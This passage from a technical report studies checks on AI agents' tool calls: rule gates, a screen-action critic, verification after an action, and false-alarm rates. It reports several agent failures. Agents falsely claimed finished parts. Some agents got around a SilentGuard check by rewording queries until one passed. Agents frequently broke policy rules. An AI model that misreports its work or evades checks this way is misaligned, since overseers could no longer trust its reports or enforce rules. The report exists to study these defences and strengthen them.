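| Read first | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 |

The baggage gate was almost always wrong, although it was as deterministic as the others. A program that applies a badly written rule makes the same mistake every time. Even a correct block doesn't guarantee that the agent will complete the task. In one task, a gate kept blocking the agent, which never found a permitted alternative and failed all five attempts.

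The gates add no model calls, only some database reads. They bring little benefit where the tools themselves enforce the rules. On eight retail tasks, where the tools mostly do so, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with the gates, a difference that could be due to chance.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, did measure violations. Their system uses a language model to turn a written set of rules into gates, then checks the gates for defects before use. The table shows the share of state-changing calls by a 26-billion-parameter model that broke a rule:

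| Tasks | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
| Retail | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |

The airline baseline depends on a strict reading of the rule that customers must confirm changes. Under a more permissive reading, the baseline is 36.8%. These figures are shares of calls, not compliance rates.

The defect check matters because 37% of the candidate airline rules and 13% of the retail ones had structural defects. One rule required the agent to authenticate the customer before using any tool, including the tools that perform the authentication. Replaying old runs can reveal other mistakes. In a separate set of telecom tasks, one gate would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in runs that had succeeded.

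The wording of a gate also determines what happens when a fact is missing. If the lookup returns no risk level, "Block the refund unless the risk level is normal" blocks the refund, while "Block the refund if the risk level is critical" allows it. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer the first form for confirmations and authorisations.

The gates run in microseconds. When a language model reviewed each state-changing call instead, using a method based on one from another study, the average run took 74% longer.

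### Enforcing the order of steps

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tested gates for rules about whole procedures, written in a form of temporal logic. The tasks require 2 to 50 tool calls. In one, the agent must get a list of numbers, send each even number to one tool and each odd number to another, and add up the results. The tools do simple arithmetic and never fail, so the violations are evidence about w, the probability of a violation caused by something other than misreading.

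Seven models attempted the tasks in three settings:

- **No enforcement:** the software only scores the finished run.
- **Block and warn:** the software blocks a violating call and warns the agent. If the agent immediately repeats exactly the same call, the software carries it out.
- **Escalating block:** the software blocks violating calls and ends the run after three violations of the same constraint.

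The score is the weighted share of constraints that a run satisfies:

| Model | No enforcement | Block and warn | Escalating block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 61.7% | 71.7% | 62.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 78.9% | 96.1% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87.4% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.6% | 86.7% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 90.9% | 89.6% | 93.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.5% | 82.3% | 73.9% |
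| Kimi-K2.6 | 83.1% | 89.1% | 72.4% |

Block and warn raised the score of five models. It also raised the share of correct answers by two percentage points on average, although only Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved, by 40 and 23 points, and the other five models got worse. With the escalating block, all seven gave fewer correct answers than without enforcement, probably because it ended runs the agents could have rescued.

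The compliance score typically varied by less than five points across the five difficulty levels, although tasks took about 3 to 10 calls at the lowest level and up to 50 at the highest. Correct answers usually became rarer as tasks got longer. Without enforcement, Gemma-4-26B's share of correct answers fell from 38.9% to 25.0%.

Because the compliance score averages over constraints, it can stay the same while the share of runs without any violation falls. An agent with an independent 95% chance of satisfying each constraint scores 95% on average however many constraints there are, but only 60% of its runs are free of violations with 10 constraints, and 8% with 50. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 73.5% without enforcement but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of calls, so few of its runs can have been free of violations. It still gave the correct answer in 94% of runs.

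A gate can't enforce every rule during a run. If a rule requires the agent to close every file eventually, the software can't find a violation until the run ends. Stopping a run can also do harm, for example if it leaves a transaction half finished.

### A trained critic for screen actions

Clicks are harder to check with fixed rules, because the software first has to work out what is at the click's position. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (Lee, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trains a vision-language model as a critic to do this. Before each click, the software marks the position on the screenshot with a red X. The critic identifies what is under the mark, predicts what the click will do, and judges whether that helps with the user's task. If the critic rejects the action, it explains why, and the agent revises the action.

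The mark prevents the critic from relying on the agent's description. In one example, an agent described a click on the "Sales" menu but gave coordinates on the neighbouring "Catalog" icon. An older critic approved the click based on the description, while the new one detected the mismatch.

The critic also compares the screenshots before and after each action and keeps a short record of what the agent has achieved. With both functions, Gemini 3 Flash's average success rate on web, mobile and desktop tasks rose from 41.4% to 50.4%. On web tasks, it rose from 30.5% to 45.5%. Used alone, the check before the click raised the web rate only to 35.1%, and the record of past actions raised it to 42.9%. With an open model as the agent, the full system increased the average time per step from 8.2 to 17.4 seconds.

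Lee and colleagues measured only task success, so their results don't show whether the critic reduces rule-breaking. It could prevent violations that begin with a misplaced click. But it judges actions by whether they help with the user's request, so it might approve an improper refund that the user asked for.

On a separate set of human-labelled actions, the critic rejected 1.9% of the correct ones. Its published accuracy and F1 score imply that it caught only about 18% of the faulty ones.

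### After the act

A check after an action reads the new state and compares it with the intended one. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes checks with three possible results: the action worked, it didn't work, or the state is still unclear. The third result is necessary because some systems take time to show a change. If the refund agent pays and the account doesn't yet show the payment, a check that reported failure could cause the agent to pay again. The checks only read data, so the software can safely repeat them.

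Such a check can correct a false belief before it causes another violation, though it can't undo one that has already happened. It can also enforce duties, because an agent that learns a required notice wasn't sent can still send it. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents designing three-dimensional parts wrongly claimed to have finished a valid part in 22 of 156 attempts. When they had to measure the part before making the claim, the number of false claims fell to 5 of 156.

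The check can itself misperceive the result. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, an agent tried to delete an alarm but only closed its settings view. The critic that checked the result recorded the alarm as deleted, which gave the agent a new false belief.

### The facts a gate relies on

Every gate evaluates an action using the facts it receives. Suppose the refund agent proposes a payment because the lookup tool returned an outdated record that listed a normal risk level. If the gate takes the risk level from the same reply, it correctly applies the eligibility rule to a false fact and approves the violation. A stricter rule wouldn't prevent this common-cause failure.

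The gate can repair the error if it reads the current record from the main database just before the payment, using the customer number on the order. The effect depends on where the error arose:

| Source of the error | Gate uses the agent's summary | Gate uses the tool's reply | Gate reads the main database |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads a correct reply | Approves | Blocks | Blocks |
| The tool returns an old copy | Approves | Approves | Blocks |
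| The agent opens another customer's record | Approves | Approves | Blocks |
| The main database is wrong | Approves | Approves | Approves |

In the earlier fault tree, three fifths of the errors came from misreading the risk level and the rest from old or wrong records. A gate that uses the tool's reply stops only the misreadings and raises the compliance rate over 100 steps from 67% to about 85%. A gate that reads the main database stops both kinds of error, so the only remaining problems would be mistakes in the database itself and violations that the gate's rule doesn't cover.

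The NOMOS gates take facts from tool replies and the user's messages but never from the agent's own claims. This protects against an agent that misremembers a reply, but not against a false reply. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* read the database. In one task, the customer gave false information to obtain a forbidden cancellation. Agents with these gates handled the task correctly in all 16 runs, while those without them did so in at most one of 16 runs.

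*StateMirror* (2026) applies the same idea to coding agents. It tests a tool call's assumptions against the actual state of the files and installed software before the call runs.

A second read helps only if it doesn't have the same fault as the first. In the counting tasks, the catalogue returned the same wrong number every time, so repeating the query left 74.4% of answers wrong.

### False alarms, retries and human review

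A check that runs at every step, like the taxiing aircraft's guard, has many chances to stop a correct action. If it wrongly stops a correct step with probability a, and these errors are independent, the share of clean runs of n steps that it stops at least once is

1 − (1 − a)^n

If a check has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm at each step, it will raise at least one in about 87% of clean 100-step runs (1 − 0.98^100). To leave 90% of those runs undisturbed, its false-alarm rate would need to be about 0.1% per step.

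The next table adds the catch rate. It assumes that the agent proposes a forbidden act on 0.4% of steps, as in the earlier example without checks. The second row uses the screen critic's rates, although it may not catch forbidden acts as often as other faulty actions:

| Catch rate | False alarms per step | Compliance rate over 100 steps | Clean runs stopped at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | None | 67% | 0% |
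| 18% | 1.9% | 72% | 85% |
| 90% | 2% | 96% | 87% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 96% | 10% |

Developers can reduce false alarms without catching fewer violations by checking only the steps that could break the rule. If 20 of a run's 100 steps could break it, 20 checks, each with a 2% false-alarm rate, stop 33% of clean runs. If only one step could, such as a payment, a single check stops 2%.

Letting the agent retry a blocked step also helps if false alarms are random. The check would wrongly stop the same correct step twice in only 0.04% of cases, or in about 4% of 100-step runs in which every step is correct. But if the agent also retries forbidden actions, a check that catches 90% of them on each attempt lets 19% through overall, and the compliance rate falls from 96% to about 93%. A deterministic gate returns the same result for the same call and facts, so retrying neither clears a false alarm nor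 gets a blocked violation through.

Agents sometimes get around a check by changing the query. Dip and colleagues tested a version of SilentGuard that accepted only verified numbers but left the rejected number visible. Some agents then sent other queries until one passed, and the share of wrong answers reached 25% for one open model. Repeating actions is riskier than repeating queries. A system that sent every call twice repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run, although it helped with faults that cleared quickly.

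Developers can send alarms to a person instead. If a check runs on every step, catches 90% of errors and has a 2% false alarm rate, 1,000 runs would produce about 2,350 alarms, roughly 2,000 of them false. Reviewers who see so many false alarms may start to approve actions by habit. Checking only the 20 relevant steps in each run would leave about 750 alarms, almost half of them real.

Reviewers also depend on the facts they receive. If a reviewer sees only the outdated record that led the gate to approve the refund, the refund will look valid to them too, so the review screen should show the current record from the main database. Reviewers can still misread what they see, as the remote assistant in the Austin school bus case may have done.
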